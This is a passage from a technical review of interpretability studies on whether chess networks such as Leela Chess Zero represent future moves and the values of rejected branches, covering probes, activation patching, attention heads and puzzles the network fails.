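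To build many such pairs, a researcher can have an engine value every legal move on a large set of boards, as the DeepMind researchers did with Stockfish for their training data. The researcher then pairs boards whose current positions and best moves have nearly equal values, but whose values after some rejected move differ by perhaps 0.3. The probe must identify which board in each pair has the better rejected branch. A probe that reads only the current value would be right half the time. This test follows from the definitions of V(s) and Q(s,a), but no published study appears to have run it on a game-playing network.

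The closest published work probes language models. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on a five-by-five grid. The agent must reach a goal within 24 steps and observes only the four cells next to it, though its prompt lists everything it has already found. They defined the value of a move as minus the length of the shortest path from the next cell to the goal, treating undiscovered cells as free. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict the values of all four moves at once, including those the model would not choose.

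The probe ranked a best move first in at least about 98% of states. In 34.2% to 58.3% of states, depending on the model, the probe ranked a best move first but the model chose a worse one, so the probe's ranking did not just reflect the model's choice.

This score covers only the top-ranked move, so it doesn't show how well the probe recovered the values of the others. In a further test, Luo and colleagues trained a probe to predict the distance to the goal from every cell of the grid. It did well even for cells where a known obstacle forces a detour, making a simple count of rows and columns wrong. The distance from a cell is in effect the value of being there, so this test comes close to reading the values of unplayed branches. But the distances are also facts about the current map, and a model could compute them without representing itself anywhere else. The test also compared the probe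 with the row-and-column count, not with a probe on the raw map.

The same researchers also used WebShop, a simulated online shop. They estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that click and averaging the rewards. Because the model's policy is imperfect, these values can differ from those under perfect play. A linear probe ranked pairs of products correctly about 80% of the time.

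Work on chess networks has studied alternative moves but not their values. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used puzzles where Leela gave two lines of play about equal probability. Interfering with the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. The lines evidently compete, but Cruz measured only move probabilities and could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

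In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split a newer Leela network's activations into many separate features and found the 100 that most affected each of its top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average. This small overlap is consistent with a network that evaluates two future positions, but also with one that scores two moves independently.

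### A value for the move or for the position

Even a clear reading of 0.45 for move B could be either a direct score for the move or the value of a next position that the network represents. Two further tests that follow from the definitions could help distinguish these, but neither appears to have been run in full on values.

One way to tell the value of a future position from the value of the current one is to use two boards that lead to the same position by different moves. Suppose White wants rooks on d1 and e1. On board X the rooks are on d1 and f1, and on board Y they are on a1 and e1, with everything else the same and White to move. Moving the f1 rook to e1 on X produces the same position, Z, as moving the a1 rook to d1 on Y.

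As with the knight that could reach c3 from b1 or e2, equal values for the two moves would be only weak evidence that the network evaluates Z. Errors in those values are more informative. Suppose Z is really worth 0.50. If the signal is 0.62 from X and 0.61 from Y, the two errors are nearly the same, as they would be if both came from the same evaluation of Z. With signals of 0.62 and 0.44, the two scores probably arose separately. Some similarity is expected just because X and Y look alike, so the researcher also needs pairs of equally similar boards whose moves lead to different positions. If the network evaluates the next position, the errors should agree more closely when both moves lead to the same one.

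This test requires that the network not receive earlier boards, because they would differ between the two move orders. Leela originally took past boards as input, and Jenner and colleagues retrained it to use only the current board.

The other test changes a detail that matters only after the move. It uses the same position, but with Black's bishop on d2, and then relocates the bishop to b4, where it can block the check by moving to f8. A value signal for the position after rook to a8 should therefore drop sharply.

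Any accurate action value would also drop, so the drop only excludes rules too coarse to take the bishop into account. To learn more, researchers have to trace how the change reaches the signal. They could adapt an ablation that Jenner and colleagues devised for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between squares. It blocked the information leaving the square where a piece would land, but kept the link between that square and the one the piece would come from. The network could still process the move, but not what the piece would do on arrival.

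In the bishop example, the researcher would block the information leaving a8 in the heads that follow rook moves. If the signal then no longer drops when the bishop goes to b4, but a probe still detects the rook's move, the drop depended on a rook standing on a8. If the signal still drops, a rule about the current board may be enough to explain the drop, or the network may have another route for the same information.

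### Controls for the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed another way to detect probes that learn the task by themselves. They train the same kind of probe on a control task, whose labels are so arbitrary that only the probe can learn them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In their tests on grammar, linear probes and bilinear probes, which score two activations together by a weighted product, had higher selectivity than small neural networks at similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the measure for this problem.

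Values are numbers and not classes, so they need a version based on errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geography, shuffles the target numbers among the inputs, trains the probe on them ten times, and computes

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task)/(error on the control task)

If a value probe is off by 0.06 on average, and the same probe with shuffled labels by 0.24, the error reduction is 0.75.

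A full shuffle of the labels is too easy a comparison here because it also destroys their link with the current value. A probe that reads only the current value would easily beat that baseline. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solves a similar problem. Its probes predict whether copying a language model's hidden state into another run will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the model's chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading only how early a state comes. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same point in the chain. All 50 probes at the layers they report in the main text still did better on the real labels.

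The equivalent for game positions is to group boards by current value and shuffle the values of the rejected branches within each group. A probe that reads only the current value would predict the real labels no better than the shuffled ones, so its error reduction would be about zero. Like the matched pairs, this control is a proposal for game networks, not a reported result.

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where a piece would land two moves later. It was right 92% of the time on the trained network and 15% on a randomly initialised copy, so training had evidently made this information much easier to read. But a trained network also has better features of the current board, which may help a probe work out the future by itself. A probe on the raw board only partly controls for this, because the raw board does not contain those features in a convenient form. It helps to add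 a probe that receives the network's current value and move probabilities. A claim about the values of branches needs a result that these outputs do not already explain.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Bush and colleagues tested whether their Sokoban agent plans using a list of the actions it will take in one step, two steps and so on. They rejected that account because linear probes could not decode such a list, but the agent turned out to plan in terms of what will happen on each square. A probe for branch values may likewise fail because the network stores them in another form, for instance only as differences from the value of the best move.

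### Changing the value of one branch

To test whether the network uses the values that a probe can read, the researcher changes one value, leaves the representation of that branch's moves intact, and predicts which move the network will then choose. In the example with moves A, B and C, a network that compares the values should respond as follows.

| Change | Values of A, B and C | Predicted choice |
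|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.45, 0.20 | A |
| Raise B by 0.15 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.20 | A |
| Raise B by 0.35 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.20 | B |
| Lower A by 0.40 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.20 | B |
| Raise C by 0.35 | 0.70, 0.45, 0.55 | A |

The researcher should write down the predictions before making the changes, and afterwards use a separate probe to check that the network still represents the moves. If lowering the value of A also erased the network's representation of A, the switch to B would show only that the network cannot choose a line it no longer represents.

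A simpler mechanism could produce every result in the table. Somewhere before the output, the network computes a score for each move, and an edit that raises the score for B will make the network choose B if the increase is large enough. If these scores rank the moves in the same order as their values, smaller edits will fail and larger ones will succeed, as predicted. An edit intended to change the value of a future position may therefore only be raising the score of a move.

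The opponent's replies help to distinguish the value of a future position from the value of the current one. Suppose Black has two replies to White's move B, one leading to a position worth 0.45 to White and the other to a position worth 0.90. Black would choose the first, so B is worth 0.45. Raising the 0.90 should change nothing. Raising the 0.45 to 0.80 should make B worth 0.80 and lead the network to play it. Raising it to 1 should make B worth only 0.90, because Black would switch to the other reply. If the edit simply pushed the network toward B, its effect would not be capped at 0.90 and would not depend on which reply's value the researcher raised.

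Another check uses a later position that two different first moves both lead to by force. Raising that position's value should make both moves more attractive. The value head may also respond. Lowering A to 0.30 should reduce the value of the current position from 0.70 to 0.45, whereas a push toward B would not. But the two heads can rely on different computations, so an unchanged output from the value head would not be conclusive.

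Existing experiments fall short of this test. Luo and colleagues first changed the activations along the direction their probe used to read the values, which had little effect on the models' choices. They then learned how activations change when the values change. In the grid, they compared prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked or free. With Δv for the difference in the probe's values and Δh for the difference in activations, they fitted a matrix B that minimises

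Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

where the second term keeps the entries of B small. Adding BΔv to the activations moved the choice toward the better option more consistently, mainly in later layers. Random changes of the same size did not reproduce the pattern, nor did changes learned from shuffled data. With this steering, the smaller Qwen model's success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30%.

These controls show that the direction of the edit matters, but they don't show that the direction represents value. In the shop, the edit adds to the activations for one product and subtracts from those for another, so a direction that represents "choose this one" would have worked just as well.

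Sandmann and colleagues provide a clear case of such imitation in chess. They changed Leela's activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved many puzzles it had previously got wrong. They computed the direction of the change from positions in ordinary games, so it held no information about the branches of any puzzle. The network still switched to the correct move, often a sacrifice, as if someone had raised the value of that branch.

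Lin and colleagues ran a more specific experiment, which targeted a single branch. In one position, White can mate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, because no black rook defends it. When they copied a feature that marks squares defended by a rook onto h7, the probability of the queen's move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. This is what one would expect if the network foresaw the recapture. But whether a rook defends h7 is also a fact about the current board, and a rule against capturing defended pawns with the queen would give the same result.

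### Answers learned from search

Sandmann and colleagues explain that, for each position in its training games, Leela's policy head learns to match the share of visits that tree search gave each move, while the value head learns the result of the game. Jenner and colleagues note that the version they studied learned from searches by an earlier Leela network. Ordinary code therefore did the lookahead when the training data were made, and the network may have learned only the results of those searches.

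Those answers contain information about the rejected branches. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, selected moves in its search by the same formula as MuZero, so moves with higher values tend to get more visits. A search of 800 simulations might visit A 600 times, B 150 times and C 50 times. A network that reproduces these shares gives the moves 75%, 19% and 6%, which ranks them by value. A probe could recover that ranking even if the network represented no future positions. The shares reveal less about value when the search is short, because, as *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out, a short search mostly repeats the move probabilities it started with.

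Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) formally define this kind of learning in *Learning through Internalization*. A network internalises a slow procedure if new weights let it produce the procedure's output for every input in less time. Their examples include AlphaGo Zero. The definition does not require the network to keep the procedure's steps. The network might compress them into its layers or find a shortcut to the answer.

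Their experiments suggest one way to tell. They trained transformers to follow a simple machine through a series of states, first with every intermediate state written out and then with progressively fewer. Accuracy on inputs unlike those in training fell as they removed the written steps. A chess network that relies on stored answers might similarly do worse on unfamiliar positions than one that looks ahead. This evidence would be indirect, because a network that looks ahead still needs a good evaluator, which can also fail on unfamiliar positions.

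Perfect play does not require any lookahead either. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network built by hand from ranked rules and a table of exceptions. On a small version of Connect Four, the network gets the best achievable result from each of the 104,399 unfinished positions, whatever the opponent does. Chess has far too many positions for a complete table, but a trained network does not have to play perfectly.

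Researchers can try to rule out stored answers by matching boards on the policy's probability for the rejected move as well as on current value. A positive result would then be strong evidence. A negative result would mean little, because if the network forms its policy from the values of the branches, boards with equal probabilities will often have equal internal values too, and the matching will remove the signal the researcher is looking for.

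Testing for the values of the replies Black rejects avoids much of this difficulty. On one board, Black's two replies to White's move B leave White with 0.45 or 0.90, and on another with 0.45 or 0.50. Black would choose the 0.45 reply on both boards, so B is worth the same and a long search should give it a similar share of visits. A network that stores only the answer gains little from distinguishing 0.90 from 0.50. One that compares positions two moves ahead has to evaluate both replies, at least far enough to reject one. A network that looks only one move ahead would fail this test even if it did evaluate the next positions.

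Stored answers also complicate the test with two move orders. If the search misjudged position Z, it probably did so from both X and Y, and the network may have learned that error separately for each. The researcher should therefore measure the network's errors against the values from the search that supplied its training data, not against those of a stronger engine.

Four accounts of how a network chooses its moves then lead to different predictions:

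| Account | Values of rejected branches on matched pairs | Two boards that lead to the same position | A detail that matters only after the move | Changing the value of one branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about the current board | readable only as far as features of the current board allow | errors no closer than for other similar boards | signal changes if a rule covers the detail | no such value to change; only a push toward a move works |
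| Answers learned from search | order of the first moves readable, Black's rejected replies not | errors shared only where the search made them | signal changes on familiar kinds of board | no such value to change; only a push toward a move works |
| Future moves without values | moves readable, values not | same later moves, but no shared value | represented moves change if the best line does | no effect while the moves stay represented |
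| Future positions with values | readable, with Black's rejected replies if the network looks that far | errors shared beyond those of the search | signal changes through the represented position | choice follows the new values and allows for Black's best reply |

A network may use rules in quiet positions and represent future moves in sharp ones, so an average over all boards may hide lookahead that occurs on a few. Researchers should choose the kinds of position before running the tests and report the results for each kind separately.

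## Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero's network holds information about moves it would play later in a line, and altering that information changes the move it picks now. Jenner and colleagues showed this for the third move of a line, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Cruz extended the work to later moves and to positions with two good lines. Both studies give good evidence of lookahead, but neither measured a value for the position at the end of a line.

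### The network and its training

Both studies used a Leela network named T82, a transformer with 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues report that it has 109 million parameters, or weights, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million. T82 keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates every list in every layer. A researcher can therefore examine or replace the numbers for one square, such as h4, after a given layer.

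Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information the first square receives from the second, so each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. An extra component called smolgen lets these weights depend on the whole board as well as on the two squares.

The input gives the piece on each square, together with a fixed code for the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so the network does not have to learn this part of the geometry of chess.

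The policy head scores a move by combining the final activations on the source square, where the piece starts, and the target square, where it lands. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that Leela might also store later moves on those moves' own squares. The value head combines the activations on all 64 squares and outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

T82's policy head learned from the visit counts of an earlier network's tree search, and its value head from game results. *Chessformer* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the current network guides a search that plays both sides of a game, and the network then learns to reproduce the search's choices. A run from April 2024 searched 600 positions per move. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, T82's full training protocol was not available.

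The experiments used the network without external search, and it still plays well without it. A bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached a rating above 2600 in blitz and rapid games on Lichess.

### How the puzzles and altered boards were chosen

Jenner and colleagues did not expect Leela to look ahead on every board, so they looked for positions that are hard to judge without it. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and an annotated principal variation of at least three moves. They then used a much smaller Leela network, with only 390,000 weights, as a filter. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

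- The small network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation.
- T82 gave at least 50% to each of those moves when it received the position in which the move was due.
- The small network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, which indicates that the reply was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. Cruz, who reused the set, reports stricter limits of 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply in the small network.

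The first condition removes puzzles that a very small network can solve with simple patterns, but not puzzles that can be solved with patterns only a larger network can store. T82 has over 200 times as many weights as the small network. The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece.

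Activation patching also needs an altered version of each board. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it cut T82's probability for the original best move to below 10% and lowered the small network's log odds for that move by at most 0.2. Log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a move with probability p. They also discarded boards that T82's value head rated clearly better for the player, because a new, stronger move might have displaced the old one. From the rest, they picked the board that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

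In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, White's rook mates by moving from d4 to h4. The altered board differs on h6, which lies between h4 and Black's king, so a piece there blocks the mating check.

### One puzzle, layer by layer

The researchers patched T82's activations one square and one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the knight move fell.

In early layers, the largest effect necessarily came from h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In middle layers, it came from h4, where the rook would land two moves after the knight's sacrifice. In late layers, it came from g6, the knight's target square, which the policy head uses to score the move. Information about whether the knight's move is good thus passes through h4, the square where the rook would later land.

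The same pattern holds across the whole set. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses the largest effect among 61 squares, while the third move's target is a single square chosen in advance.

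Lin and colleagues found a similar route in BT4, a newer Leela network, on a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice and rook mate. They traced the knight move's probability back to features that detect particular board patterns. Some features on g6 detect that Black's h7 pawn defends the square. Others on h4 detect a rook attack, and a feature in the last layer carries this information back to g6. This is a single case, but they found the route without training a probe for future moves.

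### A head that carries information back

Some component has to move the information from h4 to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other head. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

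Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 takes a probability of 50% down to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so the intervention was very small.

In most puzzles the loss was smaller than 1.5, so the head is one route among several. In puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, the result reverses, and removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing the single one. The researchers suggest that L12H12 may do something else in those puzzles.

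### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

Other heads attend in patterns that resemble the legal moves of one kind of piece. Jenner and colleagues inspected random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. A rook head, for example, links h4 to other squares on the same rank or file. The researchers suspected that Leela uses these heads partly to work out what a piece will do after it reaches a new square.

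To test this, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked information leaving that move's target square, except along the link to its source square. They used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move, so that the move would have consequences to work out.

In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or a random square in the matching heads, had little effect. The drop therefore depends on both the later move's square and the kind of piece that will land there.

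This is the best evidence in either study that Leela uses information about the position after the third move, not just the move itself. It does not establish that Leela assigns that position a value. The blocked information might, for example, help the network identify the fifth move without rating the resulting position. The researchers point out that the heads probably also have simpler uses on the current board.

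### Reading the third move with a probe

The attention weights of L12H12 suggested the form of a probe. For the knight puzzle, the probe takes the activations on g6, which is known from the policy head's output, and compares them with the activations on each of the 64 squares. It gives square y the score

s(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(g6))

where h(y) is the list of 768 numbers on square y, and U and V are learned matrices that each compress such a list to 32 numbers. The dot multiplies the two short lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the 64 scores into probabilities, and the probe should give the highest one to h4. A second probe of the same form then predicts the source square, d4.

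The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the target square rose through most of the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with a 15% baseline from random weights. That baseline does not rule out that the probe computes the rook move from trained features of the current board. The causal experiments on the same squares make this less likely, because they show that the network's choice depends on the information stored there.

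The 92% figure applies to a favourable set of puzzles. Each has one clear line, a nearly forced reply, and moves to which T82 assigns at least 50% probability.

### Moves further ahead

Cruz sorted puzzles by where the moves land. Each move gets a digit for its target square, and moves to the same square share a digit. The knight puzzle belongs to the set 112, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. Cruz analysed sets with at least 50 puzzles and found that T82 processes them differently.

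| Set | Where the three moves land | Effect of patching the third move's square | Heads with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | the reply on the first square, the third move elsewhere | largest | L12H12 |
| 123 | three different squares | medium | none |
| 122 | the third move on the reply's square | smallest | none |
| 111 | all on one square | same square as the first move, so not separable | L11H10 and L11H13 |

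L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in longer lines that don't. An average over all puzzles therefore combines the effects of several mechanisms.

Cruz studied the fifth move using the longer of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles. Patching the move's target square had a clear effect in the set 11223 and almost none in 11233. This matches the order of effects for the third move, because the opponent's second reply in 11223 captures on the square where the player has just moved, as in 112, while the fifth move in 11233 lands on the square of that reply, as in 122. Head L12H12 carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's in 11223. Cruz concludes that the head responds to a pattern of squares wherever it occurs in the line, though some sets, including 12334, do not fit this account.

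Because long puzzles are rare, Cruz used looser filters to collect about 2,200 more puzzles for the seventh move. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most sets, and a probe found the square only slightly more often than a probe trained on a random network. "Seven moves ahead" is therefore the limit of what Cruz could detect. The count includes the move the network is about to play, so the seventh move comes six turns after that one.

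Lin and colleagues' tests of BT4 show a similar decline with distance. Without search, the newer network solved 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% of mates in three, 77.6% of mates in four and 70.7% of mates in five. A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both players' turns. Solving one does not prove that the network represented all nine, since a familiar pattern can be enough to find the first move.

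### The opponent's reply

Jenner and colleagues did not find that Black's reply matters as much as the rook move, even though a sacrifice on g6 works only because of how Black must answer. In most of their puzzles, the reply has the same target square as the first move, so patching cannot separate their effects. But Cruz also found no significant direct effect of the second or fourth move in puzzle sets where those moves have their own target squares.

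The network still contains information about the opponent's moves. In puzzles with five different target squares, Cruz's probes located these moves with high accuracy, usually best in layer 13, although the fourth move was harder to predict than the fifth. A random network also did fairly well on the first two moves, which makes the result for the opponent's first reply less impressive.

Jenner and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak causal effect. The opponent's best reply may be so obvious that the network hardly has to store it separately, or removing that reply may leave the first move looking just as good. The second explanation fits a network that compares values, since removing the best reply to a move can't make the move worse. The weak effect is therefore compatible both with a network that evaluates the replies and with one that barely processes them. A better test would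 strengthen a bad reply and check whether the first move loses probability, but neither study did this.

### Two lines at once

Cruz's experiment on alternatives addresses the comparison of lines, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. It required puzzles with two separate lines, A and B, under strict conditions:

- T82 gave at least 30% to each of the two first moves.
- It gave at least 70% to the second and third moves of each line.
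- The first and third moves of the two lines landed on four different squares.
- One line was the principal variation, which had three moves and did not end in mate.

The altered board also had to make both first moves worse. Of just over four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the criteria. The published patching results cover four sets, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

Patching the target square of B's first move consistently raised the log odds of A's first move, and vice versa. Patching the square of B's third move often raised the log odds of A's first move too, so the odds the network assigns to that move depend partly on information about a later move in a line it may not play.

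Move A's probability could rise when move B's falls without any internal comparison of the two futures, because the policy head's probabilities add up to 1. Suppose A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching cuts B's weight to a fifth of its original value before the probabilities are rescaled, A rises to about 70% although its score has not changed. Cruz reports log odds, which include this rescaling. The raw scores for A would show whether the change to B reached A earlier in the network.

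Other results suggest that the two lines stay largely separate until the output. In Cruz's two-line puzzles, L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with little exchange between lines. Lin and colleagues measured a similar separation in BT4. On boards where the top move led the next by at least 80 percentage points, removing a feature that supported a move changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, and later features for other moves by 1.8%.

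A search can keep lines of play separate, since a program can evaluate each future position independently and compare the results at the end. But every policy head compares move scores, and doing so compares future positions only if each score comes from a value for the position that the line leads to. Cruz also found connections between lines in a few hand-made puzzles with two different mates.

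### Future moves without a measured value

The effect on the chosen move has the strongest support of the four requirements for lookahead by comparison. Changing a single attention weight, or the activations on a single square, often greatly changes the preference for the first move.

There is partial support for the first requirement, that the network represents an anticipated position. The probes recover the squares of future moves, and the ablation in the piece-movement heads suggests that T82 processes what a piece will do after it lands. Neither study decoded the resulting board, which in the knight puzzle has a black pawn on g6, no pawn on h7 and a rook on h4. A network could store "rook to h4" as the usual follow-up to this sacrifice without representing the opened file, and a probe for the move would succeed either way.

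Cruz's two-line puzzles partly meet the third requirement because both lines contain a later move that affects the choice, but they do not provide a separate value for the rejected line.

Neither study tests the second requirement, a value signal that varies with the anticipated position. The patching experiments measure the log odds of the first move, and the probes predict squares. Jenner and colleagues used the value head, which rates the current position, only to filter altered boards. The patching results also cannot isolate a value, because the altered boards change too many things at once. A piece on h6 removes the mate, makes the rook's move less attractive, lowers the value of the position after the sacrifice and probably lowers the value of the current position too. An activation copied from h4 could carry any of these differences.

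Rerunning the probe after each patch would at least show whether the network still represents the rook's move to h4 or has lost the line altogether.

The choice of puzzles adds another difficulty. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves because, when it fails, there is no reason to expect the best line inside the network, and any other line would be hard to identify. This makes sense for finding future moves, although Sandmann and colleagues later found similar traces of the correct line in puzzles that Leela gets wrong. But solved puzzles are a poor sample for finding values, because the current and future positions along a solved line have nearly the same value.

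Lin and colleagues found features in BT4 that track the value of the current position. One in the last layer is active on every square when the network rates the board above 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and another is active on every square when the rating is below −0.8. On a sample of boards, these descriptions were right for 89.9% and 83.1% of the activations, respectively.

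## When Leela's move disagrees with its own valuation

Puzzles that Leela gets wrong are more useful for looking for future values than puzzles it solves, because when the network misses a win, it tends to give the current position a low value, although the position after the winning move should have a high one.

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles of this kind. For each one, they gave the network two boards, one after the winning move and one after the move it had chosen instead. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value head gave the player a higher win probability after the winning move. Their work first appeared in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, and they have since revised and retitled it.

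### Reading the policy at every layer

The puzzles come from the logit lens, a method that feeds the activations after a middle layer directly into the network's output head. This gives the output the network would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Leela rescales its activations after every addition, so Sandmann and colleagues kept the later rescaling steps and set only the later layers' contributions to zero. The policy head then turned the activations on all 64 squares into move probabilities.

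This reading has no trained parameters. Some other versions of the lens learn to reproduce the network's final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

The researchers number the 15 layers from 0 to 14. In a tournament where every policy played its most probable move, the policy read from the input alone had an Elo rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 after layer 5, 1082 after layer 10, 1356 after layer 12 and 1670 after layer 13. The full network reached 2268. The middle layers therefore yield policies that play weak but recognisable chess. But their rankings of the moves have little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12, and the network never uses them to choose its move. A move may rank first at layer 5 simply because it is a capture.

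### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is the most probable one at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They applied the same filters for difficulty and forced replies as the earlier lookahead studies. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the preceding correct moves had been played. The same filters left 23,601 solved puzzles, so forgotten puzzles are not rare among hard tactical positions.

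The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and its first move is usually a check or a capture. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. The correct line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of those mates are mates in two.

In one mate-in-two position, Black wins by taking on f1 with the queen, with check. The move has a probability of 46% after layer 0, 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 5.8% in the final output. The network instead retreats the queen to c8, which has a probability of 37%.

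The 46% after layer 0 probably reflects a bias toward captures, since four queen captures share 98% of the probability there. By layer 12, the other three have almost no probability. A puzzle can count as forgotten even if the correct move led only because of an early bias like this. However, in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, and only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, removes it from first place.

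### The value head on the next board

In the position with the queen capture on f1, the value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning and a 96.0% chance of losing. It gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and a 0.3% chance after the queen's retreat to c8.

The averages show the same pattern less sharply:

| Puzzles | Win, puzzle position | Draw | Loss | Win, after the correct move |
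|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

In the original puzzle position, the policy and value heads largely agree, because neither finds the win. They disagree only when someone makes the moves and runs the value head on the resulting positions.

The choice of puzzles probably raises the 97.0% figure, because the set includes only positions where the network finds the rest of the line after the first move. A network that can find the right moves from a position is more likely to rate that position highly.

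The two heads can also disagree in the opposite direction. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tested AlphaZero on a game small enough to compute the true value of every position. In many cases the policy chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss, and the value errors were largest on positions that rarely or never came up in training. Determining which head is wrong therefore requires an independent check, such as a strong engine's evaluation.

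*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) measures the size of such disagreements. It compares the ordinary policy p with a second policy q that takes the value predictions into account, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

which is zero when the two policies are identical. If p gives two moves 20% and 80%, and q gives them 90% and 10%, D is about 1.36. Unlike a count of reversed preferences, this measure separates a narrow miss from a complete reversal.

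### The Bellman check

A low value at the puzzle position could mean that the value head is wrong about the position, or that it correctly predicts the network's own mistake. To distinguish these, Sandmann and colleagues used the Bellman equation for an imperfect player to average the values of the next positions:

V̂(s) = Σ π(a|s) V(s′)

where π(a|s) is the final policy's probability for move a, and V(s′) is the value head's reading of the board after that move, converted to the viewpoint of the player who made it. The researchers then compared this one-step expansion V̂(s) with V(s), the value head's direct reading of the puzzle position.

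Take an invented position with two legal moves. A sacrifice leads to a board with a 90% chance of winning, and a quiet move leads to one with 10%. If the policy gives the sacrifice 20% and the quiet move 80%, the expansion is

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.26

A value of 0.26 is right for a player who usually misses the sacrifice, and 0.90 is right for one who always finds it. If the value head outputs 0.26, that is consistent with the policy, even though the value head would assign a much higher value to the board after the sacrifice than to the board after the other move.

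The averages over the real puzzles were:

| Puzzles | Reading | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | direct | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% |
| Forgotten | one-step expansion | 23.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% |
| Solved | direct | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% |
| Solved | one-step expansion | 70.4% | 13.6% | 16.0% |

The closest matches are the win probability on forgotten puzzles and the loss probability on solved ones. The other entries differ by about 5 to 8 percentage points, mainly because the direct reading gives a draw a higher probability.

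In the expansion, the correct move contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points, or 56%. The policy gives it an average probability of 16.9%, and the positions after it have a win probability of about 76%. Most of the remainder comes from moves that lead to level or slightly better positions.

Averages can agree even when individual puzzles do not. The researchers published every move's probability and value for six forgotten puzzles, which is enough to work out the expansion for each:

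| Correct move | Its final probability | Win after it | Win, direct reading | Win, one-step expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 5.8% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| Rook takes on g7 | 31.6% | 99.5% | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Pawn to g5 | 11.2% | 98.3% | 1.8% | 11.6% |
| Queen takes on c8 | 28.7% | 100.0% | 12.3% | 28.9% |
| Rook takes on g4 | 12.1% | 97.9% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
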